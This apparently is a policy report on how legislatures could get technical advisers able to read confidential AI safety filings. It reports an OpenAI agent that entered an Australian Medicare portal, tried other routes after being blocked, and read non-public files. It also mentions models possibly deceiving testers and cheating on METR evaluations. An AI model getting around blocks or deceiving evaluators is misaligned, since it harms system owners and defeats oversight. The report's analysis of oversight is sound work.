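| Case | Who could see the evidence | Who could understand it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946–1977 | The joint committee and its staff; few other legislators | Long-serving members and staff, with help from scientists | Strong influence over policy, then abolition amid charges of promoting the industry |
| Missile defence, 1987–1988 | Congress received the full study; the public got it without three chapters | OTA's staff and advisers, who explained it to legislators | No deployment, for several reasons |
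| Technical Advisory Group, from 1997 | The Senate Intelligence Committee and its advisers | Outside experts chosen for each subject | Little public evidence, except for two reports on Russian social media activity |
| Iraq estimate, 2002 | Every member, in secure rooms; few personal aides | Centrifuge specialists; a generalist could have spotted the dissent | Congress authorized war; the CIA's view of the tubes proved wrong |
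| Telephone records, 2010–2011 | All members in 2010; in 2011, all senators but few House members | Any reader could grasp its scale; judging its value took an investigation | Two renewals, then an end to bulk collection in 2015 |

In most of these cases, the evidence came from the government, and agencies with different interests contributed to it. The Iraq estimate included the Energy Department's doubts because that department helped write it. An AI developer, by contrast, writes its own filing, so if its safety team argued for three weeks about whether a model was deceiving its testers, the quarterly summary might record only the company's final view. The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations could provide a second opinion, but Congress would not be entitled to their full assessments.

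AI models also change faster than the systems in the older cases. When OTA's public report on missile defence finally appeared, the first satellites were still at least seven years from deployment, so the delay did limited harm. A seven-month dispute over what to release about an AI model would last through two quarterly filings, and the company might have replaced the model before legislators could discuss the findings openly.

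The older disputes also began with more agreement about the facts. Everyone accepted that the walls of Iraq's tubes were 3.3 millimetres thick, but they disagreed about what the tubes were for. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR couldn't settle on a measurement of the model's time horizon, because the result depended so heavily on how METR scored cheating. A legislator would have to understand that scoring choice before she could ask what the model might do.

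Outside researchers can test many AI models once companies release them, which gives legislators an advantage that the atomic energy committee's colleagues lacked, because nobody outside the government could experiment with a hydrogen bomb. A committee could compare a developer's confidential claims about a model with what outsiders later found, and question the developer's next filing more closely if the two didn't match. This would not help with models that a company uses only internally, which are the ones the quarterly summaries cover.

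## How do state legislatures and other parliaments get technical advice?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report to state officials, so their legislators will have AI regulators to oversee even if Congress never passes the FRONTIER Act. Legislators in 48 states also introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer. In most states, legislators work part-time and have few advisers.

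### Full-time and part-time legislatures

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which represents the 50 legislatures, sorts them into three groups. The averages below come from its *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021), which uses surveys from 2014 and 2015, so pay will have risen since.

| Group | Time on the job, as a share of full-time work | Average pay | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|
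| Full-time (10 states) | 84% | $82,358 | 1,250 |
| Hybrid (26 states) | 74% | $41,110 | 469 |
| Part-time (14 states) | 57% | $18,449 | 160 |

All three states with frontier reporting laws have full-time legislatures. A state without one would have more trouble overseeing a copy of California's law. Part-time legislatures meet for two to six months a year, and four of them meet only every other year, according to ADEA's *State Legislatures Overview*, a guide from an association of dental schools. Wyoming's constitution allows 40 legislative days in odd-numbered years and 20 in even-numbered years (Squire 2017).

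Texas is one of the four states whose legislatures meet every other year. If Texas had a law like SB 53 and a developer reported an incident in July 2027, the legislature would not meet in regular session until January 2029. Committees can meet between sessions, but members with other jobs have less time to attend.

Members also leave often. MultiState, a lobbying firm that works in state capitals, calculated that in 2022 incumbents retired from or lost 1,451 of 7,386 state legislative seats, about 20%. It found that after those elections at least 30% of members were new in California, Colorado, Oregon and Wyoming, partly because states had just redrawn their districts. Turnover was high in both California's full-time legislature and Wyoming's part-time one, so paying members properly doesn't guarantee that they will stay. California also limits members to 12 years in the legislature.

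With enough staff, a legislature can preserve some of what departing members knew. NCSL counted legislative staff in 2021 and published the totals as ranges. The table shows those totals divided by the number of legislators.

| Legislature | Members | Staff | Staff per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 535 | About 15,000 | 28 |
| California | 120 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 17 to 25 |
| New York | 213 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 9 to 14 |
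| Illinois | 177 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 6 to 11 |
| South Dakota | 105 | 25 to 99 | Less than 1 |

California has nearly as many staff per member as Congress, while New York and Illinois have about half as many or fewer. These totals include clerks and press officers, so they don't measure how many people could interpret a safety test.

### What California's legislators can draw on

California's legislative committees employ policy advisers called consultants, who analyse each bill before the members vote on it. If the Office of Emergency Services (OES) chose to forward an incident report, a consultant would probably read it first.

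The Legislature also has a nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, whose 43 analysts and about 13 support staff mainly study the state budget. The office could tell legislators whether OES had asked for enough money to hire people who understand AI, but judging a developer's tests is well outside its usual work.

California legislators can get scientific expertise through the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit that the Legislature asked for in 1988. Since 2009 it has run a fellowship modelled on the AAAS programme in Congress. Alberts et al. (2025), who include some of its founders, report that 172 scientists with PhDs took part in its first 15 years. Three state grants worth $31.5 million helped complete an endowment that pays for up to ten fellows a year, and donors pay for most of the rest.

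Legislators didn't want fellows at first, and some told CCST that they didn't need scientists telling them what to do. The early fellows gave them some reason for doubt, because CCST had chosen them mostly for their research, and a few struggled with work that changed daily and often fell outside their fields. CCST now ranks candidates on five qualities, with leadership potential listed first and scientific and technical ability last. This suits a job that consists largely of explaining things to politicians, but a good explainer won't necessarily notice that a developer tested the wrong version of its model.

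In a survey after the programme's first decade, 89% of 67 former fellows said their offices had changed course after a fellow corrected a technical misunderstanding, and 56% said this happened weekly or monthly. Fellows have reason to remember the times when people listened to them, and the offices weren't asked to confirm their answers. Still, former state senator Sam Blakeslee said fellows could recognize when lobbyists were misusing poor science, which is close to what a reader of an AI filing would need to do.

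The state has few fellows for its size. A 2026 CCST notice offers up to 15 places, split between the Legislature and the executive branch. The current fellowship runs from November 2, 2026 to October 31, 2027, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *CCST Science & Technology Policy Fellowship* (2026). A fellow could help a committee with OES's first annual report on AI incidents, but the fellowship would end before the second.

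Before CCST expanded the programme into the executive branch in 2019, legislators worried that fellows would pass confidential information between the two branches, which often disagree, because fellows train together and keep in touch. CCST says it keeps firewalls between fellows in different branches. A fellow at OES, for example, might know what was in a developer's quarterly summary while a fellow working for an Assembly committee was preparing questions about it, but SB 53's need-to-know rule would bar them from discussing it.

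Some former fellows stay long enough to build experience. By 2024, 36% of former fellows worked in California state government. Laura Shybut, a fellow in 2017, became chief consultant to the Assembly's energy committee and has hosted fellows there.

New York and Illinois do less to provide their legislators with technical advice. Assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, was unusually well qualified because he has a master's degree in computer science, but a legislature can't rely on voters to elect such people. Illinois has a nonpartisan research commission that mostly forecasts revenue and analyses spending. Former CCST fellows have helped set up programmes in Washington, Idaho and Massachusetts, but Alberts et al. mention none in New York or Illinois.

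### Federal secrets in state capitals

State legislators have no general right to read federally classified material. The Department of Homeland Security can sponsor clearances for state officials who need them, mostly in policing and emergency management. The director of OES might therefore hold a clearance that the legislators who question him lack.

Suppose federal scientists find that a new model gives substantial help with a dangerous pathogen, classify the result and warn OES. OES then asks the Legislature for $5 million to prepare but can't explain why, so legislators must approve or refuse the request without knowing the reason. California's members of Congress might have read the same finding, but they couldn't pass it on either.

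The filings that developers send to OES under SB 53 aren't classified, so this barrier doesn't apply to them. The Legislature could amend its own law to give one of its committees the right to read them. It would then need a few people who could understand the filings, and it could find some through its existing fellowship programme.

### Germany, Britain and the European Parliament

Several European parliaments have offices that resemble OTA, though all are much smaller.

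| | Germany's Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB) | Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) | European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About a dozen researchers | About 20 permanent staff, plus doctoral students on three-month placements | 27 members in the parliament elected in 2019, with a small support unit |
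| Who chooses the subjects | Members from each party on the research committee | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | The panel |
| Typical output | A long report or a shorter background paper | A briefing of a few pages | A study by outside researchers, often with policy options |

A research institute in Karlsruhe runs TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, under contract. Any committee or party group in the Bundestag, the parliament's lower house, can propose a study, and the members who choose among the proposals normally decide by consensus. This gives minority parties more influence over TAB's agenda than the minority party in the US Congress had over the agenda of OTA, Congress's former technology assessment office.

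TAB's full studies often take more than a year, but it can work much faster. In spring 2023 it published a background paper on ChatGPT and similar systems that explained how they worked and their possible uses and effects. According to Transformer, this was among the first parliamentary studies of generative AI and appeared six months after ChatGPT's release. GAO's generative AI assessment took much longer, though it covered different questions and went through a more extensive review.

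TAB could be quick partly because it was explaining published research. It doesn't normally handle secret documents, and its researchers work for the institute rather than for the Bundestag. That independence helps people trust their reports, but it would also make it harder to show them a developer's unpublished tests.

In Britain, separate bodies provide technical advice and read classified material. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) writes briefings for all MPs and peers. Its staff interview researchers, officials and companies, send drafts to outside reviewers and publish the final versions. A member with no scientific training can read one in 20 minutes.

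The nine MPs and peers on the Intelligence and Security Committee oversee the intelligence agencies and are bound by the Official Secrets Act. They can see highly classified material, though ministers may withhold some of it and the prime minister may remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports. In 2025 the committee complained that its staff was too small and was based in the Cabinet Office, part of which the committee oversees.

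The committee's 2013 inquiry into Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, shows what generalists can and can't judge from secret evidence. Huawei sold equipment for Britain's phone network and paid for a centre where British staff with security clearances checked it for weaknesses. The committee objected that Huawei employed the people checking its products, and said that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, should employ them instead. Members could see the conflict of interest without reading any code, but they depended on GCHQ to tell them whether the checks were any good. The government left the staff on Huawei's payroll and gave GCHQ more control over the centre.

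An AI developer that pays its own safety assessor would raise the same concern. However, the committee's remit covers the intelligence agencies and a list of other units, so it doesn't automatically include the AI Security Institute, which is part of the science department and tests advanced models. The government exempted the institute from its usual pay limits to attract top specialists, so the people in Britain best placed to interpret AI safety evidence work for ministers.

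STOA has a broader political base than the national offices, since several of the European Parliament's committees send members to it. Committees and individual members suggest subjects, the panel picks some, and its staff hire universities or consultants to research them, mostly from public sources. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, but doesn't entitle the Parliament to read those reports. Members of the Parliament can read some classified EU documents in secure rooms, but unlike members of Congress, they need a security clearance for the most secret ones. They also can't simply bring a STOA contractor with them.

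### Australia questions OpenAI

In October 2026 a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned OpenAI directly about a breach of Australian government systems. On June 18 an experimental OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. The agent was looking for information on medical spending and tried other routes after the site repeatedly blocked it, according to 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, an Albanian report based on Reuters. The portal held totals rather than individual patients' records.

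OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government on September 10 by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Sam Altman declined to appear at the hearing on October 6 and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who apologized.

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had existed for less than seven weeks. The opposition had proposed it (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*), and the government agreed. Its 12 members came from both houses. They had to examine 13 areas, from copyright to national security, and report by November 30 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*).

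Most of the questions reporters recorded were about who had told whom, and when. Members asked why OpenAI hadn't contacted ministers directly. Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. That admission is a strong argument for mandatory reporting, and members needed no technical training to ask the question that led to it. Andrew Hastie, an opposition member, asked Kwon for a 60-second "elevator pitch" on the benefits of AI, which gave the company a chance to promote itself.

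Other answers needed follow-up questions from a specialist. Kwon said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorized internet use. An expert would want to know how often the alarm misses a breach. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia. The strength of that reassurance depends on whether the search would have recognized such a breach.

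It isn't clear who was helping members with such questions. *Senate report on adopting AI* (Australian Cinematographers Society, 2024) lists a secretary and several research officers for the Senate committee that studied AI in 2024, and none of their titles suggests a technical specialist. The new committee also heard from academics and AI safety organizations that week, but most of them appeared after the companies, which testified on the first day.

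Parliament streamed the hearing, so the public could judge Kwon's answers but not check them against the agent's logs. None of the press accounts mentions the committee receiving the logs either. Australian committees can take evidence in private, but it is unclear whether this one did. Six days after the hearing, the committee sent the prime minister a letter with its early recommendations. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter.

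The letter asked that independent experts have access to developers' systems and report risks and incidents to the government, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. The final report, in November, proposed evaluators with "employee-like access" and a standing parliamentary committee on AI, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). A permanent committee could build up knowledge that a three-month inquiry can't. But if the evaluators report only to the government, committee members will still have to ask ministers for the findings.

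### Who has both the skill and the access?

None of these legislatures routinely gives its own technical experts access to secret AI evidence. Germany comes closest. Its parliament's small intelligence oversight panel, which is separate from TAB, can appoint an outside expert to investigate a particular matter if two-thirds of the panel's members agree. In 2014 the panel appointed Jerzy Montag, a lawyer and former member of parliament, to examine the case of a neo-Nazi informant for the domestic intelligence service. The same power could let it appoint someone who has tested AI models.

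In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge outside Parliament, oversees how the intelligence agencies and police use surveillance. A Technology Advisory Panel of scientists and other specialists advises him. The 2016 law that created the panel requires it to report to the commissioner and to ministers, so Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has no equivalent advisers of its own.

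## Does better technical advice change what legislators do?

Legislators may not oversee regulators any better when someone explains the evidence to them, though the case for hiring technical experts assumes they would. Most members of Congress apparently never read the full 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq, and an adviser can't help with a document that legislators don't read. Two theories of how legislatures work suggest when expertise should matter, and a few experiments have measured what happens when legislators get more of it.

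### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) described two ways for Congress to watch an agency. In a "police patrol", a committee looks for problems on its own initiative, for example by reading a sample of the agency's files. With a "fire alarm", Congress makes rules that let outsiders find out what the agency is doing, then waits for them to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers alarms because patrols use up time on agencies that turn out to have done nothing wrong, while an alarm requires little of legislators until someone complains. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that individual legislators must then decide whether to intervene.

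An alarm works only if an outsider knows that something has gone wrong and is free to say so. Few people outside the developer and the regulator know what a confidential AI filing says, and most of those who do know have a reason or a legal duty to keep quiet. Victims of an incident could complain, but they may not know about it. Australian officials learned that an AI agent had entered their Medicare portal only because OpenAI emailed them. Whistleblowers can still speak up, at some risk to their careers.

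Proactive oversight matters more when the evidence is secret, but only if the people doing it understand what they find. Between 2005 and 2011 Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras that Boeing built along the border and that never worked properly. According to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023), signs of technical trouble had appeared by 2007, but nobody seems to have raised them in oversight. Congress relied on Boeing's assurance that it was using "proven technology".

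A committee can check a regulator's work by sampling it. Suppose a regulator receives 40 incident reports in a year and mishandles half of them. If the committee's expert picks four at random and asks what officials did about each, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mishandled case. If officials mishandled only one of the 40, her chance falls to 10%. But they can't predict which four she will pick, so they have some reason to handle all of them properly.

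### Why a chamber pays for specialists

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel's informational theory starts from the fact that legislators vote on policies but care about results. In a simple version, the result *x* depends on the policy *p* and on something legislators don't know, ω:

*x* = *p* + ω

If a legislator's loss is the square of the difference between the result and what she wanted, her average loss is the square of the average difference plus the variance of ω, the unknown factor that affects the result. She can make the average difference zero by choosing a suitable policy, but only information about ω can remove the variance. Members who want different results therefore all benefit from a specialist who learns what ω is.

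A legislator has little reason to become a specialist, because she would do all the work and her colleagues would share the benefit. In Krehbiel's theory, a chamber solves this by giving committees special powers over bills, which gives their members a reason to acquire expertise.

Legislators must also decide when to believe their specialists. In an example based on a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, the right level of supervision for a developer lies somewhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and only a specialist who has read the filing knows it. She always wants supervision 10 points stricter than the committee does. The committee can't trust an exact number from her, because she would gain by exaggerating.

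The committee can trust her to say whether the right level is above or below 30. If she says "below", the committee will choose 15, the middle of that range, and if she says "above", it will choose 65. When the right level is exactly 30, she wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. She prefers 15 when the right level is lower than 30 and 65 when it is higher, so she has no reason to lie. But if she wanted supervision at least 25 points stricter than the committee did, it couldn't learn anything from her.

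A committee can therefore learn something from an adviser with a known bias, but it will learn more from one whose aims are close to its own. The theory also predicts that legislators will trust groups whose members have different politics.

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, found some support for the theory in a state legislature that he doesn't name. After the legislature abolished a joint committee on veterans' affairs, the share of veterans bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Cosponsorship of other bills did not fall similarly. Members may have stopped supporting veterans bills because nobody was explaining them any more, though something else could have changed at the same time.

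### A trial with congressional offices

To test the effect of advice directly, researchers have to give it to randomly chosen legislators. Crowley, Scott and colleagues did this with 96 congressional offices in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021). The treatment group got the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme that asks an office what it needs to know and then arranges meetings with suitable researchers. The other offices received publicly available research materials. The trial covered only child and family policy.

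About six months later, 23.3% more offices in the treatment group than in the control group had introduced a child or family bill that mentioned research. Staff in the treatment group also valued research 7% more as a way to understand issues, but they did not value it more for making specific policy decisions or defending positions they already held.

These results suggest that advice changed what the offices wrote, but not necessarily that it improved their bills. Crowley and colleagues counted a bill as using research if, for example, it called for a new study, but a sponsor can add such a call without having read any research. The people who developed the programme also evaluated it.

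### Briefings in a state legislature

Zelizer's main experiment tested whether private briefings changed legislators' positions on bills. While working as an intern for a state legislature's Veterans Caucus, he offered briefings to 76 legislators. For each legislator, he randomly chose four of 16 veterans bills to explain. This produced 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without.

Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of those he hadn't. The difference of 5.4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 9.6, so the briefings could have had quite a small effect or more than doubled the cosponsorship rate.

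One bill had a serious drafting error, which the briefings criticized. About 93% of legislators who weren't briefed on the bill voted for it, and support was about 17 points lower among those who were. This is the closest either experiment came to oversight, because advice about a hidden fault seems to have changed votes. But this is only one bill, and Zelizer chose it after the fact. The sponsor had also corrected the error before the vote, so some of the briefed legislators may have been reacting to a problem that no longer existed.

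Zelizer's second study found that advice also spread between officemates. Sharing an office with a legislator he had briefed had nearly 80% as large an effect as being briefed, but only for bills that reached the floor. He couldn't tell whether legislators discussed the bills with their officemates or simply copied them. If filings are classified, members without access can only copy those who have it. A few well-informed members might then lead the rest to a sound decision, or might mislead them, as critics of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought it had done.

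Both researchers studied public bills, so neither tested oversight of secret material. The legislators could check the advice with anyone they liked, and no company or agency decided what evidence the advisers saw. A later trial by Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, examined state legislators' use of research in public statements, which is even further from reading a regulator's files.

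### Do legislators want to know?

Some legislators may lack the time or incentive to oversee AI regulators, however good the advice they receive. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, reports a field experiment in which most state legislators showed no interest in learning their constituents' opinions. Legislators who ignore information that could help them win re-election seem unlikely to study a table of test results.

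Legislators do seem to accept help that takes them little effort. All 76 legislators agreed to meet Zelizer, and he briefed 74 of them in person. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten congressional offices made 79 requests for evidence in an earlier pilot of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) found that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often than scholars had thought. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* concludes that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do.

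MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committee chairs can use oversight to look good to constituents and interest groups, but secrecy weakens this incentive. A chair who finds a flaw in a classified test report can't announce it. An adviser could suggest a related question for the chair to ask in public, such as whether the regulator has ever repeated a developer's tests itself. But the adviser can't make a chair want to embarrass a regulator from his own party. That reluctance may matter less once Democratic chairs oversee a Republican administration.

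### Expertise as ammunition

Parties also use experts to defend positions they have already taken. In 2017 a House science subcommittee heard from three witnesses who doubted the scientific consensus on climate change. A Democratic staffer told the Brennan Center for Justice that her party's response was to look for "the loudest and most prolific person we can think of". (That staffer may have been right about the tactics, but such a hearing won't teach anyone much about the climate.)

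The effect of Zelizer's briefings also varied among legislators. The briefings had little effect on members who rarely supported the sponsor's other bills, and a growing effect on those who often did. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) likewise found that the same additions to research materials affected Democratic and Republican state legislators differently.

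But in Zelizer's third study, where a bipartisan caucus of new legislators discussed randomly selected bills, support for those bills rose most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. He isn't sure why, though members may have been less suspicious of a bill once they had heard its sponsor's colleagues explain it. This is some reason to have one adviser brief both parties in the same room. Congressional staff may also be more willing to trust a nonpartisan adviser than the climate hearing suggests. One study that the Brennan Center cites found that even the most ideological staff trusted Congress's support agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their views.

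### Industry experts and independent verifiers

Many people who can judge AI companies' filings have worked for those companies. The Crawford and Sobel example suggests that their advice can still be useful if the committee knows which way they are biased. A former OpenAI employee would also know what records the company keeps. The bigger danger is an adviser whose bias nobody has noticed, or one who still works for the industry. *Limits of Lobbying* reports that, in experiments in two states, a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than professional lobbyists did, so hiring an adviser as permanent staff might also make members more willing to listen to her.

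Independent verification organizations could make much of this expertise unnecessary. If a licensed verifier has tested a model and explained what is wrong with it, a committee needs someone who can follow the explanation, which is easier than repeating the tests. But the FRONTIER Act would give Congress only the public version of each assessment, and a committee that obtained the full version would still have to judge the verifier's work and the Under Secretary's response. With verifiers, Congress would need fewer experts, but still some, perhaps one or two per committee.

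### Could a chatbot read the filings?

An AI model could compare a developer's latest quarterly summary with the previous six in minutes and list every test that no longer appears. An overworked aide might never find time to do this. However, the rules on sensitive material make it hard to use a model this way.

House staff may use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot for official work, but current guidance bars them from putting sensitive material, such as constituents' information, into a chatbot, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). A developer's trade secrets would very probably count as sensitive too, and an optional *Template Congressional Office Generative AI Use Policy* lists confidential committee material alongside classified information.

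The Senate's rules are looser, or at least less clear. In October 2025 the Senate created two tiers of approval, one for tools that handle non-sensitive data and one for tools that handle official Senate data. Its three approved chatbots became the first tools in the second tier in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. The policy isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether "official Senate data" includes a company's secrets. The approval memo doesn't mention classified material. The New York Times asked about it, but neither party's spokespeople on the Intelligence Committee explained their rules, according to the newspaper's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.

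Staff don't always know or follow the rules. Most of those who spoke to The Washington Post said they didn't know them, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had disciplined someone for a violation. One Republican aide had uploaded years of text messages to a personal Claude account. An aide who did the same with an OpenAI filing would be giving the company's secrets to Anthropic, its competitor. Using ChatGPT instead would mean asking OpenAI's product to assess OpenAI. A committee could avoid the leak by running a model on its own secure computers, but a person would still need to check the model's work. This summer an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted Claude's summary of an amendment into the public record without removing the chatbot's time stamp.

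For now, chatbots are more useful for preparation that involves no secret information. An aide can ask one to explain a confidence interval or suggest questions about a developer's published safety framework. One House subcommittee has already used AI to propose witnesses and draft questions for a hearing. But training is scarce. In *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026), Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that teaches congressional staff to use these tools, said that many staffers had never written a prompt.

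### What an adviser can and can't fix

| Why oversight fails | Would an expert adviser help? |
|---|---|
| The committee has a filing but misreads the results | Yes, this is what she is best at |
| The developer left out an important test | Often, if she knows which tests to expect |
| The committee doesn't know that a document exists | Sometimes, if she knows what records companies and regulators usually keep |
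| The regulator refuses to hand a document over | No, the committee needs a subpoena or a stronger law |
| The adviser herself may not read the document | No, she needs permission or a clearance |
| The chair doesn't want to investigate | Rarely, unless she finds something he can't ignore |

An expert can help a committee get information from a regulator as well as use it. A generalist might ask for "all information about loss of control". Someone who has run safety tests would ask for the alert logs from one week in June, the names of the staff who reviewed them, and the regulator's notes on what the company said. A regulator would find the second request much harder to answer with a summary, though the committee's chair would still have to sign it.

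## What has been proposed to give Congress AI experts who can read secret material?

Members of Congress and outside groups have written bills to revive OTA and to strengthen GAO, and some members want a committee devoted to AI. None of these plans has become law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

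### Reviving OTA

Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, introduced bills in 2001 and 2003 to give OTA $20 million a year, close to its old budget. *Another Physicist Congressman Attempts to Revive the Office of Technology Assessment* (Ambrose, 2016) reports that each bill had more than 60 cosponsors from both parties, but neither got a vote. At a 2006 hearing, Vern Ehlers, a Michigan Republican and also a physicist, said Congress was managing without OTA "not particularly well, but not particularly badly either". Holt later asked for only $2.5 million, which the House rejected in 2014 by 248 votes to 164. Thirty-one Democrats voted against him, though he would have lost even with their support.

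OTA came closer to reopening in 2019, when the House included $6 million for it in a spending bill. The final act left the money out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. That year Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to modernize and rename the office. LegiScan's legislative database entry, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019), lists 51 Democratic sponsors and one Republican. The bill died in committee, as did a 2022 version. Takano tried again in 2023, and Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced a companion bill, but neither advanced. In April 2024, Takano asked House appropriators for $6 million to reopen OTA under its existing law (*Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano*, 2024).

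On October 29, 2026, Takano introduced the current version, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act (H.R. 10946). The four other sponsors are Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte, according to the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the only Republican sponsor, also introduced the FRONTIER Act.

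The bill would fix several of the old office's weaknesses. MeriTalk reports that any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and that the office would have to answer within 14 calendar days. The board would still approve major assessments, but would try to divide them evenly between the two parties' requests and publish a yearly count. The office would also look for important new technologies before anyone asked, and would coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work.

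Getting an answer in two weeks is fast enough to be useful. If a member asked about a 45-day emergency order under the FRONTIER Act on the day it arrived, she would have her answer with a month left. She could also avoid revealing secrets by asking general questions, such as how many test runs a developer needs before it can claim that failures are rare.

However, the bill doesn't specify funding. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* reports that the most recent request was for $6 million. GAO's budget request for fiscal 2027 works out to about $268,000 per post, including overheads. At that rate, $6 million would pay for about 22 people. If each of the 535 voting members asked one question a year, each employee would have to answer one roughly every two weeks, leaving little time for assessments.

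The bill would let the office appoint experts from universities, research institutes and industry for up to a year, with measures to prevent or reduce conflicts of interest. This could bring in people who have recently tested frontier models. But if their clearances took as long as House staff clearances do, their appointments would end before they could read anything classified.

MeriTalk's and FedScoop's accounts of the bill don't mention security clearances. The previous version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), has no provision on them. A revived office could still do secret work, since the old OTA wrote a classified report on missile defence without a special clearance rule in its founding law.

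The 1972 Act also lets OTA's board issue subpoenas by majority vote, and the 2023 version would have kept this power. The board has six members from each party, so a subpoena would need support from both. The new bill would require the office to publish completed assessments, which seems to conflict with reading confidential filings. But the 1972 Act exempts material that security laws protect, and the 2023 version left this exemption in place.

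The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, supports the bill. Its *I Want My OTA* (2026) reports that AI companies' lobbyists have been offering Congress draft legislation. One provision would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An independent office could tell members which of this year's incidents would have met that test.

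### Building on existing agencies

In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration proposed a plan to strengthen existing agencies, which included a congressional science and technology adviser and a coordinating council. According to the Congressional Research Service, the academy didn't evaluate whether to revive OTA, because Congress had been building up GAO's technology assessment since 2002. So its recommendations aren't evidence that a revived OTA would work less well than the academy's plan.

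The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), created by Congress, has drafted two bills of this kind. When it published its summaries, the commission was still seeking sponsors for both bills in each chamber.

NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's science team, STAA, into law. Any member or committee could ask STAA to evaluate a technology assessment that the president or an agency had sent to Congress. These evaluations would suit the technical assessments that accompany emergency AI orders. STAA could hire AI specialists outside the usual civil service rules and give classified briefings. It could also take on fellows for up to two years, but they could not publish commercially valuable information.

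The draft authorizes $13.4 million a year, though Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. At GAO's average cost per post, this would pay for about 50 posts, a third of STAA's likely size in fiscal 2027. The draft doesn't specify whether the money would add to the team's existing funding or replace it. The amount makes sense as an addition, but would mean a severe cut if it were a replacement.

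The authorization would last ten years, according to NSCEB's summary. Establishing STAA in law would make it harder to abolish, but OTA is still established in law and has had no staff for three decades. When House appropriators proposed deep cuts to GAO in 2025, GAO officials warned that technology assessment could disappear, according to CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*. The Tech FUTURES Act wouldn't prevent that if Congress stopped funding the work.

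NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create the adviser that the academy recommended. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would choose the adviser from six candidates, three from the Congressional Research Service and three from STAA, for a renewable five-year term. The adviser would answer members' questions, lend staff to committees and help them recruit technologists. NSCEB says the adviser's office would direct members to existing help and do its own research when nobody else could.

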